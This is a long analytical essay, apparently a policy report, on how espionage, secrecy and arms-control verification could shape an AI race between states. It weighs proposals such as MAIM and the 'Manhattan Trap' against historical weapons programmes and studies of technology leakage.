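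Better intelligence would prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also cause attacks that would not otherwise happen. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will readily start a war over AI, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) as science fiction. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. But they think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a state could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An accurate spy report of such progress might therefore lead to war.

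### When inspection reveals too much

Arms control could reduce both the fear and the need to guess, yet states agree to it less often than its benefits would suggest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off. As Katzke and Futerman summarise it in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), states keep arming when any monitoring strong enough to reassure a rival would weaken the inspected state's security too much.

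With made-up numbers for illustration, say a state gains 4 by cheating on an agreement but loses 10 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability q, its expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 10q, so q must be at least 0.4 to make cheating unprofitable.

Stronger inspection also exposes more of the inspected state's secrets. Suppose the harm to that state from this exposure is 10q², where q is the detection rate, and the agreement is worth 1 to it. It will accept inspection only if 10q² is no more than 1, which means a detection rate of at most about 0.32. This is below the lowest rate that would deter it from cheating, so no agreement is possible.

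If a better inspection method cuts the harm from exposure to 2.5q², the state will accept a detection rate of up to 0.63, and any rate between 0.4 and 0.63 makes an agreement possible. Inspectors can now catch cheating while seeing less of everything else, so neither state has to become more trusting. The experimental techniques for proving compliance have the same aim.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. With the original method, the agreement would also be possible if it were worth 1.6 instead of 1. But if cheating gained 8 instead of 4, the detection rate would have to reach 0.8, and the loss from exposure would be 6.4. Doubling the gain from cheating quadruples how much the agreement must be worth. An AI system that could give one state military dominance would increase both the value of an agreement and the gain from cheating.

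Katzke and Futerman also describe later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which relates the trade-off to two features of a technology. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to tell them apart. If it is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, inspecting it also reveals many other things. Arms control is therefore easiest for a technology whose military use is distinctive and separate from the rest of the economy and armed forces.

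By this standard, Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about a ban on developing superintelligence. They expect superintelligence development to need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. They also suggest keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

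Their optimism seems too strong, because a superintelligence project might look much like an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research itself. A company could use the same chips to train a product and to develop its successor. Inspectors could count the chips without knowing how the company was using them.

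### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could hold each other back without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then physically attack data centres if these failed. Knowing this, the rival would be reluctant to seek such power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank review of the debate, treats the core argument as a forecast of what great powers will do out of fear for their survival.

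MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which nuclear states deter each other by being able to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so they have to know about it in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. Espionage therefore helps to keep the peace under this arrangement, and making projects secret again could weaken deterrence.

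Hendrycks and Khoja report Jason Ross Arnold's objection that rivals' AI development is hard to observe and that sudden advances could catch states off guard. They also report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but reply that the race to superintelligence causes them and that they would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce both problems through verification, gradual escalation, and talks about what each side considers unacceptable.

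This reply is right to compare MAIM with an unrestrained race instead of a world without competition, but it doesn't show that states can get the information MAIM needs. If verification supplies that information, the transparency-security trade-off returns, because a state has to let a rival inspect the project the rival is threatening to sabotage, and an inspector who maps a data centre to check compliance also learns where to strike it.

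Deterrence also requires states to have some understanding of what will trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line for nuclear deterrence, while AI development has no event as obvious. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, makes a similar objection when it tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence.

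Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does propose a threshold, which it calls an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. US generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

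The comparison is imperfect because everyone can see that something has happened when a power grid fails, whereas the share of a company's research done by AI may rise gradually and out of sight. A government could cross the threshold without its rival noticing, or its rival could wrongly conclude that it had. States can tolerate ambiguity about how a state will respond more easily than ambiguity about whether the forbidden act has taken place.

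According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if the recursion turned out to be faster. Even a few months might not be enough if a spy's report took weeks to arrive and a government needed several more weeks to decide whether to believe it.

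Another objection is that sabotage may not punish a state enough to deter it. Rehman and colleagues note that a state loses roughly as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the attempt slower and more expensive, because the state would have to protect its data centres, and that the state might choose less risky methods. This is a more modest claim than saying that the threat would deter the state. Protecting the data centres could also alarm the rival, so under MAIM, states should avoid hardening them in ways that others would see as a serious escalation.

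A state that followed the advice against hardening, and tolerated weak security for the sake of stability, would probably lose some of its technology. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", and they observe that lax security leaves the information at most AI laboratories within easy reach of well-resourced states. Poor security reveals a project's capability, but it also exposes model weights and training methods to theft. Some defences could perhaps stop that theft without preventing sabotage or hiding the project.

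*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the key people already know about the threat and don't think it a bluff. It also expects deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a project needs. It still doesn't reject deterrence, since the risk of escalation would rise under an ordinary race too. In their 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja likewise present MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to more verifiable arrangements. Treating MAIM as temporary makes the case for it more plausible, but also more dependent on solving verification in the meantime.

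### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the possibility of attack to argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that might motivate such a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that America's rivals may steal enough to keep pace if espionage is possible, and may attack to stop the project if it is not.

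Whether these two possibilities cover everything depends on which effect of espionage is meant, learning how close the leader is or stealing its technology. A rival may manage either one without the other, which gives four cases:

| | Rival can steal the technology | Rival can't steal the technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival can see how close the leader is** | The lead shrinks, though a rival without enough chips may still attack | An attack is most tempting |
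| **Rival can't see how close the leader is** | The rival may catch up, or copy an old system and wrongly think it has | The leader may succeed unnoticed, unless the rival attacks on suspicion |

The dilemma describes the two cases in the top row fairly well. It assumes that a rival that can't steal the technology would still know enough about the project to fear it. This might be true, because a large data centre is hard to hide, but a rival that knows only that the project exists might wait too long.

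Katzke and Futerman discuss three ways to escape the dilemma. Rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might mislead rivals about its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might not risk an attack because it thinks its own chance of winning is good enough, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

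The dilemma has some further gaps. A rival that steals every new model three months late is still three months behind, which may decide the race if progress is fast enough. A rival that cannot steal the technology may conclude that attacking a nuclear power is worse than losing, or may accept a deal. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against counting on a long and secure lead, but it doesn't prove that every attempt to race must fail.

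Katzke and Futerman believe states can avoid the race because it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument requires the racer to get more than the other state, but the printed table swaps the two payoffs, giving the racer 0 and the other state 2. With the payoffs corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, which supports their claim that verification needn't be perfect.

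However, the result depends heavily on how bad it is for a state to hold back when its rival does not. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 11% to 86%. A value this low would fit the paper's own assumptions better, since it treats being at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence as a worst-case outcome. A state could therefore sincerely prefer a ban and still demand strong evidence that its rival was complying.

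### Paying for restraint with technology

If inspectors can't provide that evidence, a leader might offer to share technology in return for restraint. A follower that already benefits from the leader's AI may have less to gain by secretly developing its own. If sharing reduces the gain from cheating from 4 to 3 in the inspection example, the necessary detection rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3. That is just below the 0.32 that the inspected state will accept, so an agreement becomes possible without better inspection.

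If cheating could not be detected, the shared technology would have to remove the whole gain from cheating, which seems hard if that gain is military dominance. Shared technology might also help the follower to cheat. A leader could reduce this risk by providing access to a model over the internet instead of handing over its weights. It could then end the access if the follower broke its promise, but it would need some way to detect that.

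A promise to share later could be broken once one side has won. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical deal in which China agrees to let Western states develop their own advanced AI if China gets there first. According to the paper, keeping China to its word would require both sides to build safeguards into the AI systems and let each other check them during development. This would take unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive technology either side has, so the promise would bring back the inspection problem it was supposed to avoid.

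### Simulation games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their conclusions on *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game usually played by four teams. Two teams play states, mostly the United States and China, and two play AI companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for military strength, cyber power and political influence. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree, without knowing the others' choices. Teams can also keep their actions and research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

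Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Afterwards they separately listed what they had noticed, then grouped their observations in a session led by a fourth researcher. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games included it. The victims often didn't notice until late in the game, when they discovered that poor security had undone much of their earlier work.

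Late in the game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The second alliance could then steal the first one's research, sometimes even after the first had pooled its defences. Thefts in the final turn often destabilised the game. Some thefts led to further attacks and others to negotiations. In some games nobody reacted, so both sides went on to deploy their systems.

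The games offer some support for the fear of preventive attack. The facilitators report that in "quite a few" of them, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. China's team learned, sometimes from public research and sometimes from spying, that Alphabet was close to the most advanced AI in the game. Katzke and Futerman cite this pattern to support their argument, but "quite a few" is too vague to show how often to expect an attack.

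The facilitators also noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilising than growth in cyber power. They suggest that this might be because teams built up their armed forces in public but could expand their cyber power in secret. But openness also had a drawback, because when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as possible.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but they rarely prioritized inspecting companies. The best outcomes came from early cooperation, followed by agreements with strong verification.

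These patterns should not be treated as forecasts. The game has a cyber-power score, secret actions and rules that let teams steal research, so frequent theft may partly reflect what the designers expected to matter. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe or North America, many already worked or were training in AI, and those playing the Chinese government had no experience of running it.

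The players also risked nothing by attacking. A government that might lose a city would probably be more cautious than a team near the end of an afternoon game, although it would also face pressures the game leaves out. Above all, the facilitators didn't compare otherwise identical games with and without espionage. The game can suggest how theft and secrecy might upset a race, but testing whether they do would require running the same scenario many times and changing only what the teams could see or steal.

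## How long military secrets lasted and how much theft helped in past races

Past weapons programmes offer better evidence than simulation games about how long governments keep secrets and how much rivals gain by stealing them. In five well-documented cases, from the Manhattan Project to South Africa's bombs, rivals knew or suspected that a programme existed before they knew how far it had got, usually by years. Stealing secrets helped rivals, but they still had years of work to do.

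### The Manhattan Project

Information about the first atomic bombs leaked even though the United States, Britain and Canada built them under some of the tightest security of the Second World War. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes an official history's count of over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, mostly through carelessness, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. A wartime press report described in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* named Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the bombs, and its director, Robert Oppenheimer.

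Soviet spies knew of the atomic bomb project before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report on how to build a uranium bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month President Roosevelt heard about it. The Soviet government did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after other information had arrived by a different route.

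Germany apparently never learned of the Allied atomic bomb project during the war, though the Soviet Union found out about it almost as soon as it began. When German physicists interned in a bugged English house heard about Hiroshima on the BBC in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe that it was an atomic bomb.

The methods for building the bomb leaked almost as fast. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have found themselves, because they had no plutonium to study. Soviet agents also reported on the bomb's capability, saying that the first test would take place on 10 July 1945 with a force of about 5 kilotons. The test took place six days later and was at least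 four times as powerful.

The Americans hid their intentions better than their designs. Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks Hiroshima came as a shock. Hiroshima also changed Soviet policy more than the stolen designs had, and the Soviet Union began to race in earnest only after it. In May 1945, after years of receiving intelligence, the leaders of the Soviet project were asking for another 400 people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

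### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme range from six months to two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the programme, puts it at one or two years at most in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, gives a year or two, relying on Holloway's book. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's spying alone. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports a biographer's much higher estimate that Norwood saved the Soviet Union five years, but the biographer was her friend and the article calls the book controversial.

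*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet atomic project by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. That is a plausible guess about the American project, which had to try several methods at once, but it reveals little about what was holding up the Soviet one. The staff also credited part of the gain to Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but conceded that he might have passed on nothing before he left.

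Many of the witnesses to how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb program had reputations to protect. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was responsible for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this claim in *The Khariton version*, but Yulii Khariton had been the bomb's chief designer. Scientists did admit that the intelligence had helped them avoid unproductive approaches.

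In his essay *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can give a good estimate of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project, since the Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. They did so because they didn't entirely trust the stolen material and most of them didn't know it existed. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues where his answers came from, so he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

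The larger delays came mostly from shortages of uranium and problems with production plants, and had little to do with missing knowledge. In August 1945, the Soviet government didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951, the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov thought that a single find of 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is as much time as all the spies together saved by some estimates.

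The Soviet Union had the American design but still needed four years to get from the start of its crash programme to its first atomic test, while the Americans had needed about three and a half. The comparison is a little unfair because the war had wrecked much of the Soviet economy, but it suggests that a design helps little without the industry to build it.

Stolen ideas can also be wrong. Fuchs passed on early American plans for a hydrogen bomb, which first drew Soviet scientists to the subject, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The design was a dead end. The Americans gave up on it after about 1950, but Soviet scientists kept trying to make it work until early 1954. The hydrogen bomb they tested in August 1953 came from a separate idea of their own. Fuchs had also passed on a principle that later became central to the successful American design, but neither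 side saw its use at the time. A state that copies the leader's research programme also copies its mistakes, and may persist in them after the leader has moved on.

### The Soviet bomb

American officials assumed that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but they badly underestimated its progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates through declassified files. In October 1946, the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It acknowledged in the July estimate that the project's exact status was impossible to determine (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not heard about the test issued another paper that still predicted a bomb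 in mid-1953.

Espionage explains only part of this error. If spying saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That fits the loose range estimated in 1946, but is about two to three years before the date analysts later considered most likely.

Their main mistake was to conclude that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium ore for a large programme. They relied on prewar geological surveys and on the fact that the United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the uranium then known (97%, according to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*) and restricted exports of equipment. Analysts had good evidence to the contrary. From late 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. By January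 1947, the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month and saw that the result contradicted their estimate of Soviet ore, but they did not change the estimate.

Access to secrets did not make forecasters more accurate. Gordin finds that people with more classified information tended to expect a longer American nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and knew about the uranium purchases, gave Congress estimates of up to 20 years. Some of the project's physicists, who thought more highly of Soviet scientists than he did, said five or six. Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. Gordin also shows that "five years" remained a popular answer from 1945 to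 1949, partly because forecasters rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Forecasts of AI capability can also go wrong by leaving the milestone unspecified.

The first Soviet nuclear test stayed secret for less than four weeks. The US military began building a system to detect distant nuclear explosions in 1947, and by the spring of 1949 its aircraft were regularly collecting dust over the northern Pacific. After 111 alarms with natural causes, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on 3 September. Further flights, British samples and rainwater collected by the US Navy confirmed that it came from a bomb. The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium surrounded by uranium, so the US learned part of its design. President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Holloway thinks the test might have remained secret if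 the detection system had not been ready.

Stalin had wanted secrecy because he feared that news of the bomb would spur the United States to build more weapons, and it did. Burr describes the test as one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 government paper that called for a huge increase in military spending. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that a country that had tested a fission bomb so early might also be ahead on the hydrogen bomb, and Truman approved its development in January 1950. The episode supports the worry that learning how close a rival is can speed up a race, but we can't tell from it what the United States would have done if it had followed Soviet progress accurately all along rather than being surprised by the test.

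The CIA judged Soviet intentions better than Soviet capability. It repeatedly said in these years that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury considers that judgment correct. But intentions may shift with capability. Burr cites a historian who found that Stalin was more confident after the test, when he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South.

### The missile gap

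In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showing that it had a rocket able to reach the United States. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many such missiles it would deploy. Declassified American estimates from 1957 and 1958 allowed for as many as 500 by the early 1960s, and American politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this talk by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing to hide Soviet weakness, which required the same secrecy as protecting a real advantage.

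American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. They covered too little of the country to rule out hidden launch sites. In August 1960, the first successful mission of Corona, an American photographic satellite, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961, the US intelligence agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September the agencies had cut this to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high, since historians usually put the number at about four to six. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began spying for Britain and the United States in spring 1961, also reported that Khrushchev was exaggerating.

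The true size of the Soviet missile force stayed hidden for about four years. In October 1961, a senior American official announced that the United States was well ahead. Better intelligence reassured the United States but didn't stop its build-up, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians believe that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for a weakness that was now public.

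### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did medical research. Satellite photographs could show its buildings, but not whether the fermenters inside were making vaccines or weapons.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and for years some Western scientists found this credible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They documented 66 deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the accident as an example of the dangers of weapons research, but a 2023 manuscript of their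 article dates it to April 1982 and puts the deaths at over 100.

The accident created suspicion but revealed little about the programme's size or purpose, which defectors later disclosed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. The Soviet Union had hidden the programme's scale for about 16 years, although the programme employed tens of thousands of people. What the programme's military laboratories achieved is still only partly known.

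Secrecy also misled people inside the weapons programs. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance before safety. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and stopped work on them, but the Soviet Union could not be sure of that, so the American decision did little to slow the Soviet program.

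### South Africa's bombs

In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American photographs confirmed the finding. Several governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the test but continued its weapons program. It completed its first device around 1979 and had six by the end of the 1980s, according to the physicist David Albright's *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994).

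South Africa's bombs were all fission bombs that worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. (Emery-Xu and colleagues' manuscript mistakenly calls the first device thermonuclear.) Engineers can rely on this simple design without a full test, so South Africa never had to produce the kind of fallout that had revealed the Soviet bomb.

South Africa's government planned to reveal its nuclear weapons in stages if an invasion threatened, hoping that Western countries would step in. It never carried out the plan, and it dismantled the bombs in 1990 and 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme since at least 1977, but the number and type of bombs remained secret for about 14 years, until South Africa chose to disclose them.

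### The five programmes compared

| Programme, and rival kept in the dark | Existence | Capability | Methods | Intentions | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (Soviet Union) | Known almost from the start | Roughly known before the first test | Design known by mid-1945 | Plan to bomb Japan apparently hidden until August 1945 | Spies, then Hiroshima |
| Soviet atomic bomb (United States) | Assumed throughout | Progress hidden for four years, the test for under four weeks | Partly revealed by debris within weeks | Judged fairly well | Air and rain samples |
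| Soviet long-range missiles (United States) | Obvious from 1957 | Hidden for about four years | Partly known | Bluff believed until 1961 | Satellites and a human source |
| Soviet biological weapons (Western states) | Suspected from 1979, confirmed in 1989 | Hidden for about 16 years | Hidden until the defections, and partly since | Breach of the treaty suspected, then confirmed in 1989 | An accident, then defectors |
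| South African bombs (all other states) | Suspected from 1977, confirmed in 1993 | Hidden for about 14 years | Hidden until 1993 | Strategy hidden until 1993 | The owner's announcement |

The two programmes that stayed secret longest, biological weapons research and South Africa's simple bomb, did not require a large visible test. A developer can also measure an AI model's abilities indoors, so on this point these two cases are probably better guides to AI than the atomic tests of the 1940s.

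### Learning a secret and putting it to use

Civilian firms lose their secrets sooner than most of these governments did. The economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) collected estimates from 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. Rivals had little need for spies because the information spread through suppliers, customers, conferences, patents and employees who changed jobs, and because they could take products apart.

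These figures rest on what managers believed about their competitors. Managers could not count leaks they had never noticed, and they may have overestimated how much a rival understood. The firms were also protecting profits in peacetime, without security clearances or guards. AI companies fall somewhere between Mansfield's manufacturers and a weapons laboratory.

A firm that knows how a product works still has to make it. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitating a product cost on average about 65% as much as developing the original, and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a rival could copy a three-year project in about two years, saving about one. That is close to the usual estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

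The best statistical evidence on state espionage comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used a surviving database of the reports that East German informants sent home from 1970 to 1989. They matched the reports to industries and compared the flow into each industry with later changes in its gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more intelligence. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage.

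The gain was modest, and West German industry remained far more productive. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality reports, and the effect was stronger in industries already close to the West German level. This suggests that a country needs considerable skill of its own to use what it steals. Glitz and Meyersson also found some evidence that espionage displaced East Germany's own research.

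Glitz and Meyersson's estimate has weaknesses. East German productivity is hard to measure because prices in a planned economy are a poor guide to what goods are worth. The intelligence service may also have directed its informants toward technologies that the government was already promoting, which could make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out in several ways, but the service did not assign spies to industries at random. East Germany also had trouble buying Western machinery and little reason to compete, so a richer state might have gained more from the same reports.

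Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more sceptical that theft helps in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), which compares two attempts to match a leading power's weapons but gives no numerical estimate. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's new dreadnoughts. China began its J-20 stealth fighter long after the American F-22 and had access to a great deal of stolen data, yet they judge that it still fell short, above all in its engines. They argue that weapons have become so complex that the essential knowledge lies in the experience of large organisations, which hackers cannot download.

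Two cases, chosen to show a contrast, can't establish how often imitation fails. Performance data on the F-22 and J-20 are also secret, so outsiders may misjudge the gap between them. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal in 2019, and much of the disagreement is about how well one stealth fighter represents military technology in general. A country may also not need an equal aircraft if its missiles can destroy its rival's airfields. The conclusion may be becoming outdated too, because China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines. That would mean the F-22 was imitated slowly, which still supports the claim that theft alone was not enough.

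### The missing cases

All these durations come from secrets that somebody eventually uncovered. Suppose ten states run hidden programmes. Rivals expose six of them after three years each, and the other four are still hidden after 15. A historian who knows only about the six will conclude that such secrets last three years. The true average is at least 7.8 years, and it rises for as long as the four stay hidden. If South Africa's government had destroyed its bombs and kept quiet, historians might still be arguing about whether they had existed.

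Successful spies are also missing from the record. According to Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, the Manhattan Project's own historians wrote in 1944 that prompt action had stopped any substantial leak to foreign agents. Security officers listened to telephone calls and opened letters, but Wellerstein notes that they didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos. In August 1949, codebreakers helped identify Fuchs from Soviet messages sent in 1944. A year later, the American codebreaking agency AFSA (1950) claimed in a secret memo that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the ring.

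That was also wrong, because Ted Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist, had given the Soviet Union bomb secrets. The FBI never had enough evidence to charge him, and the public learned of his spying only near the end of his life. Researchers identified a fourth Los Alamos spy in 2019, according to Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* (2020). The known number of spies at the laboratory rose from none during the war to two by 1951 and four by 2019. An AI company that reports no thefts today may have failed to detect them, as the officials who wrote the 1944 history did.

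Agencies rarely publicise operations that produced nothing, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The famous cases therefore exaggerate what an average spy achieves. Gordin describes a CIA programme that began in 1949 and parachuted trained former Soviet citizens back into the country. The Soviet authorities arrested and shot almost all of them, and the CIA didn't trust the few who did send information. Glitz and Meyersson's study is less exposed to this bias because their database includes useless reports as well as valuable ones.

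The historical record leaves out secret programmes that were never discovered, which makes secrecy look weaker than it is, and spies who were never discovered, which makes it look stronger. Nobody knows the size of either group, so we can't assume that the two biases cancel out. Failed operations affect a separate question, how much a typical attempt at theft is worth. At most, history shows that well-placed spies have repeatedly beaten strong security, while other secrets of comparable size lasted for more than a decade.

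### Which cases resemble AI

The nuclear estimates probably understate what a thief could gain by copying model weights, because weights are a finished product and not just a design. None of the cases in this section involved a similar theft, so incidents at AI companies are better evidence of how often such thefts succeed.

The theft of training methods more closely resembles the older cases. Using a stolen method takes people who understand it and a great deal of computing power, much as using a stolen bomb design took physicists and plutonium. The thief may also face Kurchatov's difficulty, because a government that wants to protect its source can show the method to only a few researchers, and the rest may spend months rediscovering it. The thief may also copy a dead end, since a spy inside a laboratory sees many projects that will later fail.

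Computing power plays a role similar to uranium's in the 1940s. The leader controls much of the supply, and its analysts are tempted to treat that control as a firm limit on the rival. The Soviet Union overcame the uranium limit through prospecting, forced labour and the use of low-grade ore. Chips may be harder to replace, because making advanced ones takes machinery and experience that few firms have. Gilli and Gilli's argument about complex organisations may therefore apply better to chip factories than to AI models. But analysts could easily repeat the mistake over Bitterfeld. If they are sure that export controls are working, they will be inclined to explain away a report that the rival has chips it shouldn't have.

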